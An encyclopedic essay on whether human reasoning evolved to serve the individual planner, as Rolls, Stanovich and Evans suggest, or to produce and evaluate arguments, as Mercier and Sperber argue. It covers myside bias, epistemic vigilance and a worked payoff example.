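# The argumentative theory of reasoning and the claim that reasoning serves the individual

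## What does it mean to say that reasoning serves the individual?

Reasoning is the ability to reach or defend a conclusion while attending to the reasons for it. Philosophers since ancient Greece have mostly thought that it serves the person who reasons, by helping them know more and choose better. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue instead that reasoning evolved mainly for producing and evaluating arguments between people. The dispute is about why humans have this ability and whose interests it serves.

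The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, gives the example of someone who forgoes children for science, medicine, music or literature. Such reasoning works for the person and against that person's genes, since natural selection favours whatever leaves descendants. A woman might reason that if she has a child in the next three years, she will have to turn down a fellowship and somebody else will run the project she has spent a decade preparing, and that she cares more about the project than about the family she might have had. In Rolls's description, this reasoning produces her decision not to have children. On Mercier and Sperber's account, she might go through the same thoughts after she has already decided, mainly to justify the choice to her partner, her parents and perhaps herself.

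The psychologists Keith Stanovich and Jonathan Evans have each defended a view similar to Rolls's. The shared idea has no settled name, but "planner view" is a convenient label. On this view, explicit reasoning serves mainly to plan for the individual's own interests, meaning what is good for the person over their life, which can differ from what spreads their genes. None of the three holds it in quite so simple a form, and the differences matter.

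### Inference, reasoning and function

Inference, as psychologists use the word, is any process that produces a new belief, expectation or plan from earlier ones. Most inference happens without awareness, as when someone hears a key in the lock and expects a particular person to walk in. An intuition is a conclusion that a person holds without being aware of the reasons for it. In *Why do humans reason?* (2011), Mercier and Sperber use "reasoning" only for inference in which the person is aware of both the conclusion and the reasons that support it. They know of no evidence for reasoning of this kind in other animals or in children who cannot yet speak. The reasons can be simple. A patient who accepts a diagnosis out of trust in the doctor holds what Mercier and Sperber call a reflective belief, because the patient knows the reason for accepting it.

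Rolls uses "reasoning" differently, to mean a computation with many "if ... then" steps that leads to a plan and depends on syntax, the rules for combining symbols. In *Emotion and reasoning in human decision-making*, Rolls (2019) explains that he uses "rational" to mean only that a person reasoned with this syntactic system, whereas economists use it to mean that choices are consistent. A person who is rational in Rolls's sense can still reach a wrong answer, since he thinks the human brain is not naturally good at logic.

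Rolls uses "reasoning" more broadly than Mercier and Sperber do, because he counts planning as reasoning whether or not the planner attends to reasons for the plan. A parent who works out how to get four children to three schools with one car has reasoned in Rolls's sense. For Mercier and Sperber, the parent has reasoned only to the extent that they were aware of some facts as grounds for the conclusion, as they would have to be if a spouse objected to the plan. The two sides can therefore easily end up arguing about different things. If people in an experiment handle the reasons for their opinions badly, it doesn't follow that they plan badly. Nor does planning well show that a person succeeded by attending to reasons.

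Both sides draw on dual-process theory, the view that thinking divides into fast intuitive processes and slow deliberate ones. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) calls these Type 1 and Type 2 and narrows their definitions to a few features. Type 1 processes run automatically and don't need working memory, the limited store of information a person is currently using. Type 2 processes rely heavily on working memory and allow hypothetical thinking, in which a person keeps suppositions separate from beliefs. Speed, consciousness and correctness often go along with one type or the other but don't define it, since an expert's quick answer can be right and a slow, careful answer can be wrong. Mercier and Sperber accept roughly this division, but hold that a person's sense that one thing is a good reason for another is itself an intuition.

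The biological function of a trait is the effect that explains why the trait evolved and persisted, and a trait can have more than one. Mercier and Sperber give the example of the human foot, which serves for both running and walking. Its flat-footed posture suits walking better, which is strong evidence that walking is its main function. Similarly, they claim that reasoning is best adapted to argument, without denying that it has other benefits, including better private decisions on occasion. Examples of people whom reasoning has helped therefore can't settle the dispute.

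### Rolls: genes set goals and leave the actions open

Rolls's account of reasoning builds on a theory of emotion. In that theory, a reward is anything an animal will work for, and a punisher is anything it will work to escape or avoid. Emotions are the states that rewards and punishers produce when they arrive, stop or fail to arrive. For example, praise produces happiness, and the sound of a fast-approaching bus produces fear. When an expected reward does not come, a person feels angry or frustrated if they can still do something about it and sad if they cannot. Motivation is the state before the reward arrives, so a single goal such as food accounts for both wanting it and the pleasure of getting it.

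Some stimuli are rewarding or punishing without any learning. An animal moves away from the first painful stimulus it ever meets. Rolls estimates that there are about a hundred of these unlearned rewards and punishers, and that different genes specify each one. Other stimuli gain value by association with them, as the sight of a food does once the animal has tasted it.

Genes could influence behaviour more directly by fixing a response to a stimulus, as when chickens peck at small grains. But each such pairing needs its own genetic specification, and the animal has few alternatives when the response fails. A gene that makes sweetness rewarding is far more efficient, because the animal can then learn whatever action gets it something sweet. If a trainer can teach a rat either to raise or to lower its tail for the same food, the action is arbitrary and has no fixed link to the food. According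 to Rolls (2017), in *Evolution of the Emotional Brain*, fixed responses are more common in animals such as birds, whereas primates usually choose actions by the value of the goal. So genes specify goals rather than actions, and emotions are the states tied to those goals. Rolls presents this as an addition to *The Selfish Gene* (1976), in which the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as machines for preserving genes.

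An animal also has to choose between goals. If it is short of both food and water, it must go for the water when thirst is the greater threat. Rolls concludes that natural selection has set the strength of each reward on a common scale, so that the animal pursues each at least some of the time, in proportions that have tended to favour reproduction.

He calls this the first of two routes to action, or more plainly, "the emotional route." It can operate without consciousness, but it is more than habit. After an experimenter feeds an animal one food until it is full, the animal will not work for that food at the next opportunity if it is acting for the sake of the goal. An animal with an overtrained habit will keep responding, because the stimulus now triggers the movement directly, regardless of the food's value.

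### Rolls: plans that defer reward

The other route is reasoning in Rolls's sense, in which a person links many "if ... then" statements into a plan to obtain a reward. The plan may defer that reward, for instance when the person first works for a lesser one that makes a greater one possible. The researcher deliberates in this way.

Planning needs syntax because a plan involves several symbols and the planner has to keep track of which goes with which. Rolls gives the example of a sequence in which A does something, B is then likely to respond, and that causes C to act. "Anna will hire Ben if Chloe leaves" and "Chloe will hire Anna if Ben leaves" contain the same three people, and a planner who mixed them up would talk to the wrong person. Rolls infers that this kind of planning needs the brain's language systems. It also needs a short-term memory that can hold several steps in the right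 order. The prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, provides such a memory, which may partly explain why damage there impairs planning.

A syntactic planner lets a person make a plan for a single occasion, even one that neither they nor their species has met before, whereas the emotional route depends on what has proved rewarding in the history of the species or the individual. When a long plan fails, the person has to find out which step was at fault, and Rolls thinks this requires thoughts about one's own earlier thoughts. He builds a theory of consciousness on that idea, but the planner view doesn't depend on that theory.

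Rolls thinks the emotional route suits cases where a person must react quickly or where there are too many factors for anyone to work through explicitly. When that route keeps producing errors, the organism would do better to switch to explicit planning. He also thinks the planning system should check on the emotional one regularly and take over quite often, since otherwise planning would bring less benefit than it could.

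### Why a plan might serve the person against the genes

Genes have no interests in the ordinary sense, so saying that behaviour is in a gene's interests is shorthand for saying that it tends to leave more copies of the gene. In *The Neuroscience of Purpose, Meaning, and Morals*, Rolls (2018) argues that someone who works for a gene-specified reward, a goal such as food or sex that natural selection has made rewarding, acts in the interests of the genes. Someone who works for a rationally planned reward may instead be acting in the interests of the person, or the phenotype, his term for the individual organism as opposed to the genes it carries. His examples include a childless life of creative work, giving up having children to enjoy opera, and turning down ice cream, despite its gene-specified pleasures of sweetness and fat, to stay healthy.

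The ice cream is a weaker example than the others. A person who stays healthy may well raise more children, so planning could serve both the genes and the person. It would then override only a crude guide to what is good for both. Only the decision not to have children clearly puts the person's interests in conflict with those of the genes.

On Rolls's account, the planning system presumably evolved because longer-term decisions were sometimes better for the genes than going straight for the nearest gene-specified goal. Once people had it, they could also use it to compute goals that were better for themselves, even when those goals worked against reproduction. Rolls calls this an "unforeseen consequence" and notes that natural selection works blindly on whatever variation turns up. On this account, the biological function of the planning system is to help the genes through good plans, and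 its service to the person against the genes is a by-product.

Rolls's own work raises a difficulty for the example of the researcher. The table of gene-specified rewards in *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* (Rolls, 2023) includes parental love, and it lists a crying infant as a punisher to the parent. It also includes reputation, novelty, control over one's actions and solving an intellectual problem, so there are gene-specified rewards on both sides of her decision. Perhaps the pleasure of solving problems and the prospect of a name in her field outweighed the appeal of a child, and she used reasoning only to work out how to get what she already wanted most. Rolls remarks that rewards such as reputation can account for the pursuit of some cultural goals.

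This does not make her decision good for her genes. Gene-specified rewards are rough guides that led to descendants often enough in the past, but a person can follow one of them and never have children. She could have done that without much reasoning, by enjoying the laboratory and never starting a family, so acting against one's genes does not prove that one has reasoned. For the example to support his argument, Rolls would have to show either that reasoning supplied a goal that no gene specifies, or that she compared whole lives in a way that the emotional route cannot. The second seems more promising, because he describes the planning route as a way to obtain rewards and says less about where new goals would come from.

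Asking her would not settle it either. Rolls (2012), in *Willed action, free will, and the stochastic neurodynamics of decision-making*, discusses patients who wrongly explain their own actions. Some have had the connection between the two halves of the brain cut. Others have damage to areas such as the prefrontal cortex and keep responding to a stimulus that no longer brings a reward, even while saying that they should not. Both kinds of patient may explain an action in a way that has nothing to do with what triggered it, which neurologists call confabulation. Rolls suspects that healthy people sometimes do the same when the emotional route has guided them. He holds that people can accurately report a decision that came from explicit planning, but accepts that we may not know which kind of decision we have just made.

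### What keeps the two routes in balance

If planning often led people not to have children, the genes behind it would become rarer with each generation, so Rolls needs to explain why humans still plan. His main answer is that the arrangement is stable only if the two routes are about equally powerful, so that each sometimes guides the decision.

When two competitors are nearly equal, chance can affect which one wins, because neurons fire at somewhat random times. Rolls and his colleague Gustavo Deco studied how this affects a choice by running a computer simulation of a network of 500 neurons. Two groups of 40 neurons stood for the two options. Each group excited itself and inhibited the other until one was firing fast and the other had gone quiet, which counted as the decision. After two seconds the researchers gave both groups equal input, and each option won in about half the trials.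 The random firing before the input influenced the outcome, and from that firing alone they could predict the winner on more than 68 per cent of trials, against 50 per cent for guessing. Rolls proposes that the same mechanism settles the contest between emotion and planning, with each route providing the input to one of the groups. If so, a person with the same evidence might choose differently on another occasion.

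The simulation supports part of this by showing that noise can decide a close contest in a network of that kind. But no simulation of two equal inputs can show whether emotion and planning are closely matched, and random firing probably has less influence on a decision that someone considers for several years than on one that takes half a second.

Rolls suggests that if planning came to dominate, people with stronger emotions would leave more descendants, and over generations selection would strengthen the gene-specified rewards until they could compete with planning again. The theory therefore implies that human emotions might be as strong as they are partly because humans can reason.

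Finally, he suggests that the aims of the planning system cannot drift too far from those of the emotional system, because feelings connect the two. Gene-specified goals feel pleasant or unpleasant to the person planning, so they enter into the plan. For example, someone planning the next ten years still likes company and dislikes pain, and these feelings shape the plan.

This last idea does not quite fit with the first. The number of descendants lost to planning depends on how often planning prevails and how often its results conflict with gene-specified goals. If feelings keep those results and goals in agreement nearly all the time, people could plan most of their decisions while losing few descendants, and the two routes would not need to be equally powerful. Rolls treats the balance as a condition for stability but does not measure it. The evolutionary argument supports only the looser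 claim that planning cannot reduce the number of descendants too much.

### Stanovich's rebellion and Evans's two minds

Stanovich's *The Robot's Rebellion* (2004) also starts from Dawkins, but with a more combative aim. It adopts Dawkins's distinction between replicators, which pass on their structure through copying, and vehicles, the organisms that house replicators and whose success determines how many copies are made. Genes are replicators and people are vehicles. Humans exist because they were good at getting genes copied, and Stanovich thinks the comforting idea that genes exist so that people can copy themselves is backwards. A parent passes on a random half of their genes, and by the fifth generation the overlap with a descendant is down to one thirty-second. Stanovich sees no reason why a person who understands this should go on serving their genes. The "robot's rebellion" is his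 name for the insights and changes in thinking that would let people define their own goals.

The obstacle is TASS, the autonomous set of systems, which is Stanovich's name for the many Type 1 processes that run whenever something triggers them. According to Metapsychology's review of *The Robot's Rebellion*, TASS usually serves the person by serving the genes, since both benefit from eating and staying alive, and it favours the genes only where the two sets of goals diverge. The remedy is a slower analytic system, which evolved because some problems were too complex for automatic responses. Stanovich compares genes' control over an organism to a leash. Genes can specify a bacterium's behaviour closely, but a long-lived animal in a changing world needs a longer leash, much as a vehicle on Mars needs general goals and some intelligence because engineers' signals would arrive too late to steer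 it.

*What drives the human*, Prospect's review of the book, uses contraception to show how far people can depart from what evolution favored. Sex is pleasant because the pleasure led to offspring, but people who use contraception keep the pleasure and prevent the offspring.

About twenty years later, Stanovich restated the argument in an interview, Beautiful Minds' *Rationality, Bias, Politics, and AI*, and said more about how the analytic system could make such independence possible. The key is cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep an imagined situation separate from the real one. A child uses it to pretend that a banana is a telephone, and an adult uses it to imagine a course of action. Decoupling takes effort, and Stanovich thinks evolution has kept it that way because creatures that lost track of the real world while simulating another would not have survived. But people who can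 do it can compare a goal they don't currently have with the ones they do, and ask whether they want to have their current desires.

Stanovich worries about memes as well as genes, since both are replicators. Memes, in Dawkins's sense, are ideas and practices that spread by copying from one mind to another, and they can spread well without doing any good to the people who hold them. If the researcher adopted the ideal of a life devoted to science from her teachers and never examined it, then on Stanovich's view she is serving a meme instead of her genes. She would make the goal her own by standing back from it and criticising it, and she could follow a plan of any length without doing that.

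Evans's version is mostly about evolutionary age. He distinguishes an "old mind", which evolved early, resembles the cognition of other animals and has implicit knowledge and basic emotions, from a "new mind", which evolved late, is distinctively human and has explicit knowledge and more complex emotions. He comes closest to the planner view in work with David Over that Mercier and Sperber quote, in which conscious reasoning lets people deal with novelty and anticipate the future. But the claim that there are two minds is stronger than the claim that there are two types of process. Evans and Stanovich set the stronger claim aside when they defend the weaker one, and Evans has pointed out that some Type 1 processing takes place in brain areas that are not evolutionarily old.

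Stanovich has gone further than Evans on whose interests the new mind serves. Over and Evans (2001), in *Rational distinctions and adaptations*, report that Stanovich and his colleague Richard West tied the main function of deliberate thinking to normative rationality, the standards of good thinking and choosing, rather than to evolutionary rationality, which concerns success in reproduction. If "function" has its biological sense, that claim raises the same question as Rolls's researcher. Something about deliberate thinking must have helped our ancestors leave descendants, or natural selection would not have kept it.

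Rolls also draws the line between the two kinds of process in a different place from Evans and Stanovich. His emotional route responds to the current value of a goal, as when a monkey stops working for a juice once it has drunk its fill, so it is much more flexible than a process that has to run when its trigger appears. TASS includes skills and rules that have become automatic through practice, which no gene specifies. Rolls describes the interaction between the two kinds of process as something like a contest between equals, whereas Evans and Stanovich think that Type 1 processes yield a default answer and Type 2 processes may or may not intervene. On their account, the researcher will do whatever feels natural unless she stops to think, while on Rolls's account the emotional route might prevail even after she has thought hard.

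### Three claims inside the planner view

People who say that reasoning serves the individual may mean one of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others. The weakest claim is that a person *can* use reasoning to plan, over several steps, how to get what is good for them, even when a gene-specified reward favors something else. If Rolls's examples show anything, they support this claim. Mercier and Sperber can accept it without giving up their theory, since they allow that reasoning may have several useful effects.

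A much bolder claim is that reasoning *evolved* to plan for the individual. This claim concerns what reasoning did for people's ancestors, not the researcher's success or happiness. Mercier and Sperber propose a fair test for any claim of this kind: the function should have left recognisable marks on how reasoning works, as walking has on the foot. Natural selection could have favoured planning because people who planned for themselves had more surviving children, but not because planning led them to have fewer descendants. Neither Rolls nor Stanovich claims otherwise. Any benefit reasoning gives a person at the expense of their genes must therefore be a side effect, on the planner view as on any other.

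Another claim, that reasoning *usually* serves the individual, is about how people's decisions turn out when they stop to think. Reasoning might lead to rather good decisions even if it evolved for arguing, or to bad ones under modern conditions even if it evolved for planning. Those who hold the planning view are cautious about this claim. Rolls expects the person's interests to prevail only some of the time. Stanovich warns that people who do not understand their origins risk passively serving the goals of their genes, and he calls for a reform of how people think, which would hardly be necessary if reasoning already served them reliably.

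## What do Mercier and Sperber say reasoning is for?

Mercier and Sperber begin with the risk of being misled by other people, which a person planning alone does not face. Humans depend exceptionally heavily on what others tell them, but speakers often gain from being believed whether or not what they say is true. They think reasoning evolved because it lets people communicate useful information to listeners who have good reason to be suspicious. The speaker offers arguments, and the listener evaluates them.

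### The case against a private function

Most dual-process theorists hold that reasoning evolved to improve individual thinking, chiefly by correcting intuitions. Mercier and Sperber object that reasoning also produces mistakes, and that people who reason about something they already believe tend to defend the belief instead of correcting it. They think Evans and Over's point about novelty and foresight seems to describe learning in general. Mercier (2010), in *The Social Origins of Folk Epistemology*, makes a similar complaint about Stanovich's idea that reasoning frees people from rigid responses by letting them set aside the context of a problem, since researchers have used much the same ability to explain the behaviour of rats.

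Mercier also argues that reasoning is slow and takes effort, and that other animals get by without it, as do humans most of the time. He sees no reason to expect that evolution could produce a single procedure good enough to correct the errors of many specialised ones. He admits that this isn't a proof. The argument is weaker against Rolls than against the others, because Rolls's planner mostly does something that the emotional route can't do at all. Still, a defender of the planner view has to identify which features of human reasoning it explains that learning or foresight would not.

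### Why listeners need protection

Communication lasts in a species only if both sides gain from it on average. Otherwise, speakers stop speaking or listeners stop paying attention. Some signals can't be faked. For example, a weak stag can't grow huge antlers, and nobody who says "I am not mute" can be lying, but very little of what people tell each other is guaranteed to be true in this way.

Sperber (2001), in *An evolutionary perspective on testimony and argumentation*, describes the conflict as a simple game. The speaker gains if the listener believes the message and wastes some effort if not, whether or not the message is true. The listener gains by believing a true message and loses by believing a false one. A listener who disbelieves neither gains nor loses, apart from missing the benefit of a true message. The game has no stable solution, because speakers could freely deceive listeners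 who believed everything, and listeners who believed nothing would learn nothing.

The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid thought God had given people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe one another. A modern version of this view might rely on reputation, since people talk to each other repeatedly and could soon stop listening to a liar. Sperber thinks reputation helps but isn't enough. Someone who lied about where they were last night may be honest about whether the shop is open, and may be the only person around who knows. Ignoring everyone who has ever lied would mean losing too much useful information, so people don't do it, and an occasional lie can benefit the liar even in the long run.

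Listeners need to check what they are told to avoid being misinformed. Mercier, Sperber and their colleagues call this checking epistemic vigilance. Part of it is judging the speaker. People put more trust in speakers who seem competent and well disposed toward them. Three-year-olds already trust competent speakers more to some extent, and children learn to distrust people with bad intentions in stages between the ages of three and six.

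Listeners also judge the message itself by how well it fits what they already believe, which Mercier and Sperber call coherence checking. According to Mercier, this reverses a rule that works well for perception. An animal that sees something that conflicts with its memory should usually trust what it sees, because the world may have changed. But a person who remembers food in one place, and then hears from someone else that there is none, may be safer trusting the memory.

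But a listener who always rejected surprising messages would never correct a mistaken belief. So listeners weigh the surprise against their trust in the speaker. If a careful friend says that the bridge has closed, a listener who thought it was open will find it easier to give up that belief than to decide that the friend is unreliable.

### From checking to arguing

When a speaker has something true and useful to say but the listener doesn't trust them enough to take their word for it, the speaker can use the listener's own coherence checking to persuade them. Mercier and Sperber describe an argument as a display of coherence, in which the speaker finds premises that the listener already believes, or will accept on trust, and shows that accepting them while rejecting the conclusion would be less coherent than accepting the conclusion too.

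In *The Argumentative Theory* (2016), Mercier gives the example of Sarah, who plans to take subway line A. If Martin tells her to take line B, she may well ignore him. If he tells her that line A wasn't working this morning, she will probably change her plans. She still has to take his word for this, but it is easier to believe that he saw a broken train than that he knows her route better than she does.

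An argument can sometimes convince people who don't trust its source. As Sperber points out, even a known liar could convince people of a mathematical truth by showing them a clear proof. *Replies to Critics* (Mercier and Sperber, 2019) describes an experiment in which Mercier and two colleagues gave people equally strong arguments from sources they either highly trusted or highly distrusted. The source did not seem to affect how people evaluated the arguments, though Mercier and Sperber treat the result as preliminary.

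Finding premises is harder than it looks. In an example of Mercier's, a Frenchman called Paul, who doesn't follow football closely, hears that Brazil won the World Cup in 1964 and sees nothing odd about it. Valérie knows this is wrong, because Brazil won in 1962 and the tournament takes place every four years. Paul might not believe her about 1962, because he assumes that men know more about football. But he remembers that France won in 1998, and from that and the four-year cycle he can work out for himself that there was no World Cup in 1964.

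To persuade Paul that Brazil didn't win in 1964, Valérie has to start from that conclusion and search what she knows about football for something that would support it in his eyes, such as France's victory in 1998. Ordinary inference wouldn't lead her there, because it runs from what a person knows to what follows from it, and France's victory doesn't follow from the fact that Brazil didn't win in 1964. Nor would she find it through her skill with words or her sense of what might annoy Paul, which can only help her avoid saying the wrong thing. Mercier argues that this search needs its own mechanism and is the primary function of reasoning. He thinks the ability could have started small. Early speakers probably had fewer things they could talk about, and so fewer possible premises to search through, and they would have lost only a little effort and trust when they failed to persuade.

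Once some speakers could argue, listeners benefited from telling good arguments from bad ones, and speakers who faced such listeners benefited from finding better arguments. Mercier and Sperber call this a kind of arms race and expect it in at least some cultures. Speakers don't have to be honest for this to happen. They argue for whatever they want the listener to believe, and may hope that the listener misses a flaw.

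### A case with numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how both sides could gain. Suppose that 60 per cent of the messages a listener hears are true, and that the listener gains 10 points by believing a true message and loses 20 by believing a false one. A listener who believes everything averages 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points per message. A listener who believes nothing gets 0, so ignoring everybody is better than trusting everybody.

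Now suppose the listener can examine the speaker's arguments at a cost of 1 and correctly tell true messages from false ones 90 per cent of the time.

- True messages that the listener accepts: 0.6 × 0.9 × 10 = 5.4
- False messages that the listener accepts: 0.4 × 0.1 × −20 = −0.8
- Cost of checking: −1
- Total: 3.6

Honest speakers also gain when listeners check arguments. Suppose a speaker gains 5 if the listener believes the message and loses 1 by making an argument. If listeners ignore everybody, an honest speaker gets nothing. If listeners check, and believe 90% of true messages and 10% of false ones, an honest speaker gets 0.9 × 5 − 1 = 3.5 on average, while someone with a false message gets 0.1 × 5 − 1 = −0.5 and would do better to keep quiet.

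If liars do keep quiet, a larger share of messages will be true, and checking becomes less worthwhile. With these numbers, once about 89 per cent of messages are true, the listener does better to believe everything without checking, and then lying becomes worthwhile again. Below about 27 per cent, even checking isn't worth the effort. So arguments are most useful between people who trust each other somewhat, but not completely. Neither universal honesty nor universal checking lasts.

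The example depends heavily on how well listeners judge messages. When 60 per cent of messages are true, a listener has to sort them correctly about 64 per cent of the time to do better than someone who ignores everybody. The example also depends on true claims being easier to argue for than false ones, because otherwise listeners would learn nothing from examining the arguments. The arithmetic can show that an ability to argue could be beneficial, but not that reasoning evolved this way.

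### Intuitions about reasons

Mercier and Sperber base their proposed mechanism on a distinction between inferences and arguments. An inference is a process, while an argument is something a person can think about or say, with the premises and conclusion laid out.

Descartes's "I think, therefore I am" illustrates the difference between believing a conclusion and finding the argument for it good. Hardly anyone believes that they exist because of this argument. But most people who meet it find it obviously good without being able to explain why, and philosophers still debate the reason. For Mercier and Sperber, every argument ultimately depends on intuitions of this kind. A long argument is a series of steps that each seem right. A person consciously puts the steps together, says the argument aloud or decides to accept its conclusion, but the judgement that a step holds comes from a process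 that the person cannot observe.

Grčki (2018), reviewing their later book in *Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, The Enigma of Reason*, repeats their example of a girl called Amy who has a fever. A parent intuits that the fever is a reason to call the doctor, not merely that it is a reason, and in accepting this also reaches the conclusion "let's call the doctor."

This would explain why reasoning seems so general. The mechanism only judges whether one thing supports another, but those things can be anything from football results to a child's temperature.

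### What changed in 2017

Mercier and Sperber, in *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), argue that reasoning has a second social function, which is to justify oneself. Humans cooperate with many people who aren't relatives, so they have to judge who would make a reliable partner. They see only some of what other people do, and can interpret it in several ways, so they rely heavily on gossip and reputation. Someone who failed to turn up to help a neighbour therefore has a strong interest in giving a good reason, and the neighbour has an interest in judging whether the reason is good. Mercier and Sperber (2019), in *Précis of The Enigma of Reason*, explain that they now call their approach "interactionist" because "argumentative" covers only one of the two functions.

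In 2011 they had already claimed that people prefer decisions they can justify, but they treated this as preparation for an argument. Making justification a separate function fits some cases better. If the researcher who gave up having children for her work explains herself to her parents ten years later, she may not hope to persuade them of anything and may just want them to think well of her. But a theory with two functions can accommodate more kinds of behaviour than a theory with one, so it is harder to refute.

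Mercier and Sperber's view of the mechanism changed less than how they presented it. In 2011 they called it "our own dual-process approach", but denied that arguments came from a separate reasoning system. By 2019 they had rejected the division into two systems. They now describe nested categories, in which intuitions are a kind of inference, intuitions about representations (such as what another person thinks or means) are a kind of intuition, and intuitions about reasons are a kind of intuition about representations.

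In 2011 Mercier and Sperber allowed that reasoning in private might have helped people enough to count as a secondary function, but in the later *Précis* they call it a "mere byproduct". The evolutionary argument does not establish this stronger claim, since arguing and reasoning in private could both have benefited people.

### Doubts about the module and the scope

In the book, Mercier and Sperber call the mechanism a module, meaning roughly that it has its own function, evolutionary history and procedures, and works mostly independently of other mechanisms. Chater and Oaksford (2018), in *The enigma is not entirely dispelled*, agree that reasoning is a type of intuition but ask in what sense, if any, it is a module. The philosopher Kim Sterelny (2018), in *Why reason?*, finds the evolutionary case persuasive but is sceptical of the modular picture of the mind that goes with it. In their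 reply, *Why a modular approach to reason?*, Mercier and Sperber say that the usual objections apply to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's idea of a module and not to theirs.

That may be right about the word, but Valérie's search through her memory still looks like a problem. She draws on everything she knows about football and about Paul, and it is hard to see how a mechanism that does this could work mostly independently of the rest of her mind. However, the evolutionary argument requires only that natural selection improved some ability to find and judge reasons because people argued, whether or not that ability is a module.

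Chater and Oaksford also ask how one person's rationality relates to the rationality that comes from people interacting. They suggest that formal theories such as probability theory and game theory might help answer this. This is a fair question for any theory in which a group might reach a good answer even though each member argues one-sidedly.

Mascarenhas (2019), in *Review of Mercier and Sperber's The Enigma of Reason*, accepts their account of how people handle reasons but thinks they condemn too much of the psychology of reasoning. He uses a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs ten cents, though the answer is five. Mascarenhas points out that "ten cents" comes to mind insistently, before a person has thought about any reasons for it. Psychologists also call producing such first answers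 reasoning, and have spent decades modeling it. He thinks arguing does not explain these answers. For them, he still finds it plausible that the process aims at true beliefs and good decisions, as the older view holds.

Mercier and Sperber largely agree. Their thesis covers only reasoning as they define it, and they were arguing against the claim that deliberate thinking exists to correct intuitions and improve private decisions. In 2011 they suggested that planning and imagination may be separate mechanisms with their own functions. A planner of the kind Rolls describes could therefore exist alongside the ability they describe.

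In a note, Mascarenhas raises another, seemingly deeper problem. Speakers use reasons to influence people, but listeners examine them to learn what is true, so it is unclear why the listeners' side of the exchange should count as having a social function. Mercier and Sperber had partly answered this in 2011, when they complained that commentators took them to say that reasoning only serves persuasion. They held that the theory would make no evolutionary sense if listeners could not evaluate arguments soundly, and that reasoning helps individual thinking mainly by helping people evaluate what others tell them. So in their own account, evaluating arguments does serve the individual's knowledge, although someone else has to supply the arguments.

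### Predictions, and the charge of a just-so story

A just-so story is an evolutionary explanation that fits the facts only because somebody made it up to fit them. Mercier and Sperber know that their theory invites the charge. There can hardly be archaeological evidence that early humans argued, though anthropologists have often seen people arguing in small-scale societies. Their answer is to apply their own test and look for the marks that arguing should have left on reasoning, which psychologists can do in experiments now. They and Mercier derive these predictions:

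1. People should be good at producing and judging arguments when someone is really trying to convince someone, even if they do badly on abstract logic problems.
2. Reasoning should work best in discussions between people who disagree but have some interest in common.
3. People who produce arguments should strongly favour their own side. This is myside bias, and on this theory it is useful to a speaker, since nobody persuades others by arguing against themselves.
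4. They should also be lazy. If Martin wants to rent a flat in Brooklyn because it would shorten his commute, Sarah could raise any number of objections, and it is less work for him to wait and answer the one she does raise.
5. People who judge other people's arguments should be demanding but fair, so that a strong argument can move them even when they dislike the conclusion.
6. People who reason alone about an opinion they already hold should mostly collect support for it, which is a form of motivated reasoning.
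7. People without a strong intuition should drift toward whichever option is easiest to justify, even if it is not the best one. Psychologists call this reason-based choice.

Laziness was not on the original list. It came later, and so did the full contrast between lazy, biased speakers and demanding, fair listeners.

In 2011 Mercier and Sperber said that their hypothesis, that reasoning is for arguing, would be falsified if reasoning lacked the marks of that function, and even more so if its main features matched some other function. They said that a culture whose members could not reason, or would not argue, would also be a "deadly blow" to the hypothesis. They knew of no such culture, though they wanted richer data from outside the West.

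The psychologist Ira Noveck later asked Mercier and Sperber for clearer ways to prove them wrong, and they gave several. Researchers might show that people are deeply biased against arguments that challenge their views. They might find myside bias throughout human thinking and not only in reasoning, which would make it a poor sign of what reasoning is for. Or they might find better support for another explanation of the bias. Discussions sometimes fail because the person with the right answer can't explain it. This alone doesn't refute the theory, but the theory would be "in trouble" if such failures were more common than successes.

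Mercier and Sperber make their most specific predictions about reason-based choice. If people make a mistake because the wrong option is easier to justify, then telling them they will have to justify their choice should make the mistake more common. Giving them something else to keep in mind should make it less common, since they will have less capacity for reasoning. Other animals should not make the mistake at all. People's justifications should match their choices and sound at least somewhat convincing to others.

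Some commentators on the 2011 paper proposed instead that people argue to show off their intelligence. Mercier and Sperber replied that reasoning is more like a crow's tail than a peacock's, because someone who wanted to impress would look for the best possible argument, while most people use the first passable one that comes to mind and try another if it fails.

The theory's successful predictions support it less than their number suggests. Mercier and Sperber concede that most of them also follow from other theories, and psychologists had documented the bias toward one's own side long before anyone explained it as a feature of arguing. Mercier and Sperber claim to add an explanation of why all these features go together. The theory is most at risk from its prediction that listeners judge arguments fairly. Mercier and Sperber admit in their reply to Noveck that many researchers don't accept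 this prediction, but the evolutionary argument depends on it. If listeners dismiss strong arguments whenever they dislike the conclusion, speakers gain little by arguing, and natural selection would have done little to make them good at it.

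## Why would reasoning favour one's own side?

A defence lawyer looks for whatever helps the client and for holes in the prosecution's case. Nobody calls this a failure of reasoning, because the prosecution does the same and a jury hears both. Mercier and Sperber think people treat their own opinions in much the same way. Psychologists call this habit myside bias or confirmation bias, and most have regarded it as a flaw. It can help people persuade others, but it would be an odd flaw in an ability that evolved to help people find the truth on their own, since someone who collects only support for a mistaken belief will stay mistaken.

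Mercier and Sperber predict that the bias towards one's own side affects speakers but not listeners, and that it appears only when people defend a claim or expect to have to, not when they are simply using what they know. When people meet a claim they reject, the same bias should make them good at finding objections.

The bias can also save work if two people want the same thing. *What is the Function of Reasoning?* (Dogramaci 2020) examines an example from *The Enigma of Reason* in which two engineers, Ella and Dick, have to choose between a suspension bridge and a cantilever. Each could study the pros and cons of both designs, and they could then average their ratings. Or Ella could look for arguments for the suspension bridge and Dick for the cantilever, and each could judge the other's. Each would then have to find only half as many arguments. This works only if Ella can recognise a good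 argument for the cantilever when Dick makes one. Without Dick, she would probably choose the suspension bridge and find many reasons for it.

### Using a belief and defending it

Psychologists have applied the term "confirmation bias" to several habits, and Mercier and Sperber think some of them involve no bias. For example, someone who remembers leaving their keys in their trousers will look there first. They are trusting their memory, and haven't collected reasons to think the keys are there or ignored reasons against it. Looking in the trousers is also the quickest way to find out if the memory is wrong.

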